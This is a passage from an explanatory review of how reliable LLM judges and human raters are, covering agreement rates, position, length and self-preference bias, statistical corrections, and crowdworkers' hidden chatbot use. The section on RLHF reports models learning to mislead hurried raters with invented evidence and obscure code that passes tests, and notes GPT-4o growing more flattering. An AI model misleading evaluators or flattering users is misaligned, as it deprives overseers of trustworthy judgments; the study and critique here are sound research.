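Some questions also require the judge to know the right answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. When it first solved each problem itself and was then given its own solution as a reference, it failed in three trials.

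Practical problems can also rule a model out as a judge. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tried 37 models as judges and dropped seven, nearly all of them tiny, because they couldn't reliably give a verdict in the requested format. They also had to exclude three of OpenAI's reasoning models because content filters blocked the harmful texts the models were supposed to assess.

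### The early result with GPT-4

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 questions. GPT-4 agreed with these raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and the cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people.

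The result gave LLM judges credibility, but it partly reflects which models were compared. The six ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which hadn't been trained as an assistant. GPT-4 agreed with people almost 100% of the time when two models were far apart in quality, but about 70% of the time when they were close. When a developer compares a candidate model with its predecessor, agreement will usually be near the lower figure.

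The researchers also showed GPT-4's verdicts to raters who had chosen differently. The raters called the verdicts reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4's reasoning may have included points the raters had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

In later studies, agreement between model judges and people varies widely with the task and the judge. Biskupski and Kleber tested model judges on 534 items that mostly required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a reply encouraged illegal activity or revealed personal information. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters matched the human labels closely. But one person wrote all the labels, so the study can't show whether the judges agreed with people as well as people agree with one another.

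Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found much weaker agreement. Two open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. They gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters. The humans' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among people can't explain the gap. On average, the models scored the answers 23 and 10 points too high. An evaluator who checked only whether they repeated their scores would have thought both were excellent judges. Both models are old and small, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

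### Position, length and self-preference

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs and favored whichever answer came first in 30%. An early version of Claude favored the first answer in 75%.

Newer models still have this problem. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, most of them from 2025. Their data imply that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, chose the same reply in both orders for only about a fifth of the pairs in which the replies were similar in quality. Both models were also only slightly more accurate than guessing when one reply was clearly better. The prompt asked for a single letter, which may have handicapped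 models that normally reason at length.

Length bias, a judge's preference for longer answers, is easier to demonstrate. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-4 preferred the padded version twice, while GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred it 21 times. Human voters also favor long replies, so making the judge more like people wouldn't by itself remove the bias. Some automated benchmarks estimate the effect of length and subtract it, much as Arena does with its votes.

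Self-preference is harder to measure. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. They thought their data were too limited to settle the matter. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many early measurements have a basic flaw, because a strong model *should* prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's every time.

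Yang and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing only replies of about equal quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers paired replies whose average scores were within 0.25 points. Three experts sorted some of the hardest cases by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones 79.8% of the time. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included one of its own replies. The measure of bias is

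$$\text{bias} = P(\text{picks its own reply in both orders}) - P(\text{picks a given reply by another model in both orders})$$

The second term comes from pairs in which neither reply is the judge's own. It corrects for differences in how often judges give a firm verdict.

Eight models favored their own replies, nine favored other models' replies, and three had no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own replies (+0.307), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own (−0.229). Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own reply in both orders only 19% of the time, compared with 42% for a given reply in pairs written by other models.

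Stronger judges weren't reliably fairer, so an evaluator can't find a fair judge by choosing the most capable one. Thirteen models picked the better reply at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large. Six of them favored themselves, four favored others and three were close to neutral. LongCat picked the better reply most often (87%) and was also the most biased towards itself.

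Yang and colleagues say their method removes general preferences about style, but this seems doubtful. The second term averages over many pairs of other models' replies, so it hardly changes if the judge likes short paragraphs, for example. A judge that likes short paragraphs and also writes them would still appear to favor itself. Whether the bias comes from self-preference or style hardly matters to an evaluator, because the judge's own model gets an unfair advantage either way.

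*The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that eight models each ranked all eight models' answers to medical questions, and every judge favored its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Among the leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30, Claude Sonnet 5 had 4.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 4.62, so any of them could have ranked ahead of the other two if it had been the only judge. Averaging over all eight judges reduces the effect of a model's bias toward its own answers to about 0.15 positions.

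The two studies used different models, questions and measures, and any of these differences could explain why nine models disfavored themselves in one study and none did in the other. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by not using a model to judge comparisons that include its own answers. But models from the same developer may share a style, and Yang and colleagues couldn't separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for those of related models.

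Changing the prompt reduced the bias. The judge had to pick the better of the two replies on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of scoring each one, and the reply picked on most of the five won. This lowered the bias by 31.5% on average for four of the models that favored themselves. LongCat's bias fell by 70%, and the other three improved much less. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

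### Judging expert work

LLM judges are most useful where human judgments are expensive, but those are often the hardest judgments to imitate. The grader that OpenAI built for *GDPval* is a favorable case, because it was trained specifically to compare pieces of work as industry experts would. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while they agreed with one another 71% of the time. If guessing would have produced 50% agreement, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

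Even so, OpenAI doesn't provide automated results for all 220 public tasks, because of limitations in the grader. Claude Opus 4.1 also came first partly because the experts thought its documents and slides looked better, which a judge that reads only text would miss.

In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), physicians write a rubric for each health conversation, and a model checks whether a reply meets each criterion. The physicians do the difficult part, deciding what a good answer must contain, and they do it only once because the same rubrics are used for every model tested. The judge only has to recognise, for example, whether the reply told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. It will still miss a dangerous sentence that no criterion covers.

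The case for using a model as the judge is much weaker for research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, when two proposals answered the same question, the researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for judgments they held with strong confidence.

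The benchmark contains only the clearest cases, 92 pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers' scores matched that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time with maximum reasoning and 48% with little reasoning. With 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so even the 60% result is only just better than chance. The other models' results were consistent with guessing.

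Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the test used only 18 pairs, so the models judged only about three more pairs correctly.

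The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to good work, so the low scores don't prove that the models have bad judgment about research. But a developer that wants to know what experts think can't yet get the answer from these models.

### A test for replacing a rater

A developer can't tell from an agreement rate whether the judge is good enough, for example whether 66% agreement with experts is acceptable when the experts agree with one another 71% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. The procedure requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

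Suppose three raters and an LLM judge have each chosen one email from each of the same 100 pairs. To compare the judge with the first rater, the evaluator checks which of them agrees with more of the other two raters on each pair. Say they tie on 60 pairs, the judge does better on 18 and the rater does better on 22. The judge then does at least as well as the rater on 78% of the pairs, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 82%.

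The judge doesn't have to win outright, because it is much cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance $\varepsilon$ from the rater's figure and test whether

$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{rater}} - \varepsilon$$

They suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge in the example has to beat 62%, and its 78% is convincingly higher ($p \approx 0.007$). With 0.1 it has to beat 72%, and 78% isn't convincingly higher than that ($p \approx 0.17$).

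The evaluator then repeats the comparison, setting aside each of the other raters in turn, and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, which means two if there are three.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Including four worked examples in the prompt usually helped, while asking the model to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases. The results also depended on which quality the models were judging. With pictures of skin lesions, every model tested passed on color but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. With emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity, but for four of the ten qualities, no model passed.

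No model passed on MT-Bench, the set of questions on which Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people as often as people agreed with one another. The two results don't contradict each other. Calderon and colleagues had only about 80 comparisons per expert, and the experts agreed just 66% of the time. With so few comparisons and so much disagreement among the experts, a model may fail even if it is a good judge.

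The allowance of 0.2 lets a judge pass even if it is noticeably worse than the experts, provided the evaluator thinks the savings justify it. A pass also applies only to the kind of output tested, so a judge that did well on last year's replies may do worse on those of a new model that writes differently.

The original test works best when the same few people rate every item, but large projects usually spread the work among many raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not need the same raters throughout. It repeatedly draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's rating, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 items were often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended most on the task.

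### Correcting many automated judgments with a few human ones

A judge that fails such a test can still be useful if the developer measures its errors and corrects for them. Suppose a judge approves 62% of a model's replies to 5,000 prompts. People label a random 200 of the same replies, with these results:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve | 90 | 18 | 108 |
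| People reject | 32 | 60 | 92 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

On these 200 replies the judge approves 61% and people approve 54%, so the judge is seven points too generous. Subtracting this from its result on all 5,000 gives

$$62\% + (54\% - 61\%) = 55\%$$

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It gives the right answer on average no matter how biased the judge is, as long as the 200 replies are a random sample. Without the correction, more automated judgments would only make the developer more confident of a wrong figure. With 5,000 judgments, the margin of error around 62% is about 1.3 points, far too small to include 55%.

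The correction is itself an estimate from 200 replies, however, and it can be as uncertain as the human labels alone. If the judge's verdicts and the human labels have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $r$, the variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{2(1-r)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of automated judgments and $n$ the number of human labels. The correlation in the table is about 0.5, which makes the second term $\sigma^2/n$. That is exactly the variance the developer would get by ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human labels. The first term makes the result slightly worse, so after all this work the developer has the equivalent of 192 labels.

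A weighted version fixes this by combining the corrected estimate with the plain human average. With equal variances, the best weight on the corrected estimate is

$$\lambda = \frac{r}{1 + n/N}$$

Here $\lambda$ is 0.48, so the estimate is $0.48 \times 55\% + 0.52 \times 54\%$, or about 54.5%. It is as precise as an average of

$$\frac{n}{1 - \dfrac{r^2}{1 + n/N}}$$

human labels, which comes to 263. The margin of error shrinks from about 6.9 points to 6.0. Even with an unlimited number of automated judgments, the 200 labels would be worth only 267. The benefit depends almost entirely on the correlation:

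| Correlation between judge and people | Value of 200 labels, plain correction | Value of 200 labels, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 192 | 263 |
| 0.7 | 313 | 378 |
| 0.9 | 833 | 904 |

Another approach is to estimate the judge's two error rates separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. The simplest version uses the rates in the table, where the judge approves 83% of the replies that people approve and 35% of those they reject. If $b$ is the true approval rate, the judge's approval rate of 62% gives $0.62 = 0.83\,b + 0.35\,(1 - b)$, so $b$ is about 56%. The three corrected figures differ by less than two points, well within the margin of error.

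### A limit on what a judge can save

A much better judge would save more labels, but developers most need help with new models, which may be better than any judge available. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that in this situation the savings have a ceiling. If the judge is no more accurate at judging than the new model is at the task, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels can't exceed 0.5. The best possible correction then makes each human label worth at most

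$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.5} = 2$$

labels. A developer that needed 1,000 human labels would still need at least 500, however many automated judgments it added.

High agreement alone doesn't make a judge informative. Suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that approves every answer agrees with the true labels 90% of the time but provides no information. A second judge also agrees 90% of the time, but all its mistakes are rejections of correct answers. It rejects every wrong answer, though half of its rejections are mistaken. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels is 0.44, so each human label used with this judge is worth 1.8 labels used without it.

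High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time could overrate one model by up to 15 points and underrate another by 15, so in the worst case two models would have to differ by more than 30 points for their order to be certain. Leading models usually differ by a few points. Dorner and colleagues calculate that agreement alone would guarantee the right order only if the judge matched the true labels more than 99% of the time for every model.

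A model judge can even rank other models in reverse order. Suppose several new models correctly answer every yes-or-no question the judge gets right, and some also answer questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the questions on a well-known knowledge test correctly, grade that test's ten leading models. The resulting order was badly scrambled, though not completely reversed.

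They also used real data to calculate how far a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench, the reduction was always less than half, though sometimes nearly half. On the knowledge test it was often much smaller, and it was more than half only when a leading model graded a far weaker one. The judges in these experiments are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

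The theorem assumes approve-or-reject labels on a random sample of items, and it compares the judge's skill at judging with the new model's skill at the task. When checking is much easier than doing, a judge can be far more accurate than the model it grades. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from two to four. Using the judge's probabilities instead of firm answers also helps somewhat. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, labels for a model that was 5% less accurate became worth slightly more than two each.

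The same limit applies to human judges. If crowdworkers stand in for doctors and are less accurate than the model they are grading, correcting their votes against a few labels from doctors can at best halve the number of doctors' labels needed.

### Choosing which items people label

A developer can also reduce the number of human labels needed by choosing the items more carefully. *Metric Match* does this for a related question, how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. Several other models first score every item, which is cheap. A program then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one where the judge's correlation with those models is closest to its value over the whole collection. People label only that subset.

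The idea is that a subset typical of how the judge compares with other models will probably also be typical of how it compares with people. On 15 datasets, choosing the subset this way lowered the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and evaluators could get the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. In one medical example, this saved up to $1,042. The advantage was smaller when the evaluator only wanted to know whether the judge was above a minimum standard.

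Unlike prediction-powered inference, the method isn't guaranteed to be right on average. It could mislead an evaluator if the models share a blind spot, because a subset might then be typical as judged by all the models but not as judged by people.

### Where replacement is justified

The case for replacing people with a model judge is strongest when the question is narrow and has a clear standard, such as whether a reply contains personal information or meets an item in a physician's rubric. The developer should first have people label 50 to 100 items of the same kind and check that the judge matches their labels about as well as another person would. A judge is also good enough for discarding weak versions of a model during training, because judges agree with people most when the difference in quality is large, and a mistake at that stage does little harm.

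When a candidate model and its predecessor are close in quality, the evidence supports using a judge to reduce the number of human votes but not to eliminate them. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 783 human votes, as calculated earlier. About 400 would be enough if the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.7 with people's and the developer ran a very large number of automated comparisons. At $100 per expert judgment, that would save about $38,000. The developer would need new human votes for the next candidate, because the judge's errors may change with the model it is grading.

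Replacing human judges with a language model is hard to justify when the model doing the judging is also being evaluated, or when experts disagree about what good work looks like. It is unjustified when the study measures how a reply affects its reader, since the model sees only the text. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of decisions that European executives face, concludes that human evaluation is still the best method for open-ended tasks like these, although it tried only one LLM judge. It also describes a serious drawback of human evaluation: once the original experts are no longer available, nobody can add a newer model to the ranking without repeating the whole study.

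## How reliable are the human judges?

Raters who compare the supplier's two emails can disagree, or agree on the wrong one, for three reasons. A tired rater may misread an email or press the wrong key, which is noise. Many raters may be misled in the same way, such as by a confident tone that distracts them from a wrong date, which is systematic error. Raters may also read both emails carefully and disagree because they want different things from a supplier. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a preference usually has no "true label", so this kind of disagreement isn't an error.

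Hiring more raters cures only the noise. If each rater's score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and all raters share a bias $b$, the average of $n$ scores has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If each rater on a 5-point scale has a random error of 1 point and all raters share a bias of 0.3, the typical error of their average score is about 0.44 points with 10 raters, 0.32 with 100, and still 0.30 with 10,000. Extra raters help measure real disagreement, but they don't remove it.

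Inter-rater agreement can't reveal a shared bias, since people who make the same mistake agree with one another. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives the example of raters who consistently prefer longer replies even when length has nothing to do with correctness.

### Confident mistakes

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what an overall score leaves out. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them written by models of the time, for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or getting a fact wrong. Other crowdworkers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own standards. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and misreported source material lowered it much less, so a model could make things up and still score well.

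In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either assertively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 replies, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors, and they missed more when the tone was assertive. They also thought that the hesitant replies had more factual errors than ordinary ones, when the researchers had found fewer. (Hesitant replies tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

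The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels aren't a fully independent standard. The models are also very old, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the experiment. Later evidence on what voters reward, described below, at least suggests the same conclusion.

The usual remedy is to ask narrower questions, which works best when raters can see the answer in the reply. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.94 on whether a reply was a refusal but 0.64 on whether its facts were right. Raters' general impressions of a reply also affected their answers to specific questions. To test this, Hosking and colleagues included some replies that a model had written for a different request. These should fail on relevance, but the mismatch doesn't make their facts less true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters still marked them as less factual and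 more self-contradictory.

Asking raters about facts therefore helps only if they look the facts up. An evaluator could also remove the confident tone by rewording each claim neutrally before giving it to the fact-checker, though Hosking and colleagues didn't try this.

### Wrong answers that training makes more convincing

If raters reward replies that sound right, a model trained on their choices might learn to sound right without being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choices, and the other wrote programs.

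Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a story, and could look at the story while they did so. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups judged the model's outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

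After training, raters approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose in all three versions of the experiment:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
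| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed them. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

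In the first version, a panel of raters would have accepted more wrong answers after training than a single rater. If all wrong answers were equally convincing and raters decided independently, a majority vote of five raters would accept 76% of the wrong answers after training, compared with 65% for one rater. Before training, the majority vote would accept 33%, compared with 41% for one rater.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll have since found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues trained the models (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, ICLR Blogposts). They report that the training program cut each story to about a tenth of the average story's length. In at least 86% of the examples, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story. Because the model being trained could seldom work out the right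 answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the model could learn little except how to sound persuasive.

Fluri and colleagues repeated the version based on Arena votes, using a newer model and full stories, and this time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on both the old model and the missing text. They didn't rerun the other two versions, but they found that the programming task also cut about a third of its problems short. Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters often can't check a long source either.

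Nobody has repeated the part of the study with human raters, but the faults in training don't undermine it. It still shows that people in a hurry accept many wrong answers if a model's arguments for them are persuasive. But the study is now poor evidence that ordinary training produces a model that argues this well for wrong answers. Products such as GPT-4o provide better evidence, because training on users' approval did make a model more flattering.

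Giving raters more time is the obvious remedy. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, and take around 15 minutes to read. Raters with three minutes had access to the story but couldn't read most of it. For the answer key, three to five people answered each question with no time limit, so careful readers can evidently do the task. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the raters' time limit, so nobody knows how much each extra minute would have helped.

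Giving every rater 15 minutes would cost five times as much. A cheaper option is to have careful, unhurried raters recheck a random sample and use the difference between their ratings and the original ones to correct the rest, as a developer can correct an LLM judge with a few human labels.

### Which traits ratings reward

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measures which traits raters prefer in a reply. For each pair of replies, the researchers use a language model to label which one is longer, more confident, more polite and so on, then compare those labels with the raters' votes. They calculate each trait's "strength" by multiplying Cohen's kappa by the share of pairs in which one reply clearly shows more of the trait. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the trait doesn't predict which reply wins.

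In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena in mid-2024, voters most favored structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11) and confident statements (0.10). Admitting limits or uncertainty counted slightly against a reply (−0.05). Voters seem to reward accuracy about as much as confidence. The figure for accuracy may be too high, because a model judged which reply was more correct, and the same confident tone could have skewed its judgments.

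The researchers also used a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had judged each of 10,000 pairs. All of them favored the same traits:

| The reply | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.15–0.16 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.21 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17 |

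If every pair had a clear winner and a clearly longer reply, a strength of 0.37 would mean that non-experts chose the longer one about 68% of the time. Experts would choose it about 65% of the time. Hiring experts therefore reduces the preference for length only slightly. As with Arena's votes, these figures can't show how much of that preference is justified.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts do, and that GPT-4 Turbo may do so even more. If so, replacing crowdworkers with an LLM judge would slightly strengthen the bias. One remedy is a statistical adjustment like the one Arena makes for length and formatting and, since 2025, for sentiment.

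### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

Raters who are paid by the task earn more if they let a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first estimate of how common this is. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, then looked for signs of AI use in the text and keystrokes. They concluded that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

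*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study on Prolific, put the share of workers using AI at about a third. Asking workers not to use AI, and showing the abstract as an image they couldn't copy, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers who had given themselves away, for example by pasting in text from ChatGPT's buttons, admitted using it.

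By 2025, suspected AI use among workers depended heavily on the platform they were recruited from. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked a new Prolific group not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but with only 50 people in each Prolific group, that drop could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste made the data worse.

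These are estimates, since the researchers couldn't know who had used AI. Other reports confirm that the problem is common but don't establish how common. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a laboratory reports that one participant wrote "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", and that up to 45% of submissions showed signs of AI.

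Fully automated participants still seem to be rare. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, reports that a company study of 5,200 participants on ten platforms detected AI agents in at most 1% of cases outside Mechanical Turk. Prolific has an interest in reporting a low figure. The company also found that AI agents matched or beat people on nearly every measure of data quality, so ordinary quality checks wouldn't catch them.

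All of these studies concern surveys or written answers, and there seems to be no good estimate of how often people cheat when they compare replies. Choosing A or B takes little effort, so judges have less reason to cheat on a short comparison. The temptation is probably much greater when each judgment takes an hour. A vote also leaves no text to examine for signs of cheating.

Raters' secret use of AI is especially harmful when a study tests an LLM judge against people, because it can make the judge look much better than it is. Suppose the judge really agrees with people 66% of the time. If 30% of the raters copy their answers from a similar model that agrees with the judge 95% of the time, the study will report about 75% agreement.

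Copying a language model's answers can improve the data when raters only have to apply written definitions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with 165 crowdworkers at classifying texts from 14 published studies, and the models matched trained human coders more closely. But even a sensible copied answer is useless to a developer who wants to know what people prefer.

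*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect raters who copy their votes from a language model. The evaluator has a model answer the same questions, then takes all the pairs for which it chose, say, email A. Among these, two honest raters will agree more often when they vote on the same pair than when they vote on different pairs, because both respond to details that the model ignored. A rater who copies the model votes A every time, so their rate of agreement with another rater doesn't depend on whether the pairs match. The rater's score is the difference between the two rates, and a copier's will be close to zero.

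The method did well at finding simulated cheats who copied the model's answers or voted at random. It could fail with a rater who reads the replies and then mixes their own opinion with the model's. It also needs several raters per question. Logs of keystrokes, pasted text and time spent can also help. For a small, important study, the evaluator can watch the raters work.

### When people want different things

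When careful, honest raters still disagree, they may want different things, and averaging their votes can hide this. Suppose 80% of suppliers in one country prefer the warm email, but only 30% in another do. With equal numbers from each country, the warm email gets 55% of the votes. If the developer makes the model write warm emails for everyone, it will satisfy 55% of suppliers, but if the model uses the more popular style in each country, it will satisfy 75%.

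The same 55% could also come from a single population in which everyone is nearly indifferent. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to record who voted and collect enough votes from each group. PRISM, a 2024 dataset of about 8,000 rated conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, includes detailed information about its raters. Findeis and colleagues found that these raters rewarded length, confidence and correctness much as Arena's voters did, but preferred politer and less casual language. It's unclear whether the difference comes from the people or from the more sensitive subjects they discussed.

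*Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) uses PRISM to study how preferences differ between demographic groups. The method searches for short written principles, such as a preference for politer replies, that best reproduce a group's choices. Developers can act on these principles, whereas a table of win rates shows only that two groups differ. The HUMAINE ranking also compared groups, but only in the United States and Britain, so it provides little evidence about cultural differences elsewhere.

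It also helps to report the spread of ratings, not just the average. If half the raters give a reply 1 and half give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had rated it 3. The 2026 review suggests comparing such sets of ratings with the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how far the ratings in one set would have to move, on average, to match the other. In this example, every rating would have to move two points, so the distance is 2.

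The review recommends preserving only some disagreements. If doctors disagree about whether two drugs are safe together, the evaluator shouldn't treat their answers as matters of taste. It recommends seeking expert review, checking outside sources and assuming the worst until someone has settled the question.

### Repeating published evaluations

Repeating a study with new raters is the most direct test of whether its result depended on the original ones. The ReproHum project organises such repeats of published human evaluations of computer-generated text, which laboratories in many places carry out. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), one laboratory's report on an evaluation of fact-checking explanations, says the project aims to identify poor practices and track whether the field improves.

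The project ran into problems before it could test much. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites two 2023 papers by Anya Belz and colleagues. One attributes "the impossibility of assessing the reproducibility" of earlier evaluations to missing information, unresponsive authors and flawed experiments. The other describes a "reproducibility crisis". These findings mean that outsiders often can't check whether the original results were right, though they don't show that the results were wrong.

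A team can easily fix some of these problems by publishing its instructions, its rating screen, how it recruited and trained raters, and every individual vote.

But full documentation wouldn't make a small study repeatable. Suppose the better of two models has a true win rate of 55%, and two teams each collect 170 independent votes, the median sample size in Mei and colleagues' survey of recent papers. Even if both teams do everything right, they will name different winners about 17% of the time, and each has only about a 25% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A failed repeat may therefore mean only that both studies were too small, a problem that collecting more votes would fix. If two large studies disagree, the evaluator should look for differences in the raters, instructions or prompts.

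### AI help that points out errors

A language model can also help a rater openly, by pointing out possible errors and leaving the verdict to the person. This could save much of the time that careful checking takes. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people catch bugs. They also cite a study of debates in which two models argued for opposite answers before a judge, and more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. This finding is compatible with their own results, because their raters heard only one side, while in a debate the opponent has a reason to expose an invented quotation.

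Wen and colleagues add that most research of this kind hasn't tested the methods on subtle, misleading errors, the ones raters most need help with. Giving the assistant tools may help. Findeis found that web search and code execution often made model judges more accurate on facts, mathematics and programming. He tested models working alone, so the results don't show how much a human rater would gain from the same tools.

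Raters may also trust the assistant too much, as some of Zheng and colleagues' raters may have done when they saw GPT-4's verdicts. An assistant that finds fault with everything could therefore make the ratings worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies contain an error, and the assistant helps raters catch 60% of these errors instead of 35%, or 25 more. If its false alarms also lead raters to reject 20% of the good replies instead of 10%, they will reject 90 more good replies.

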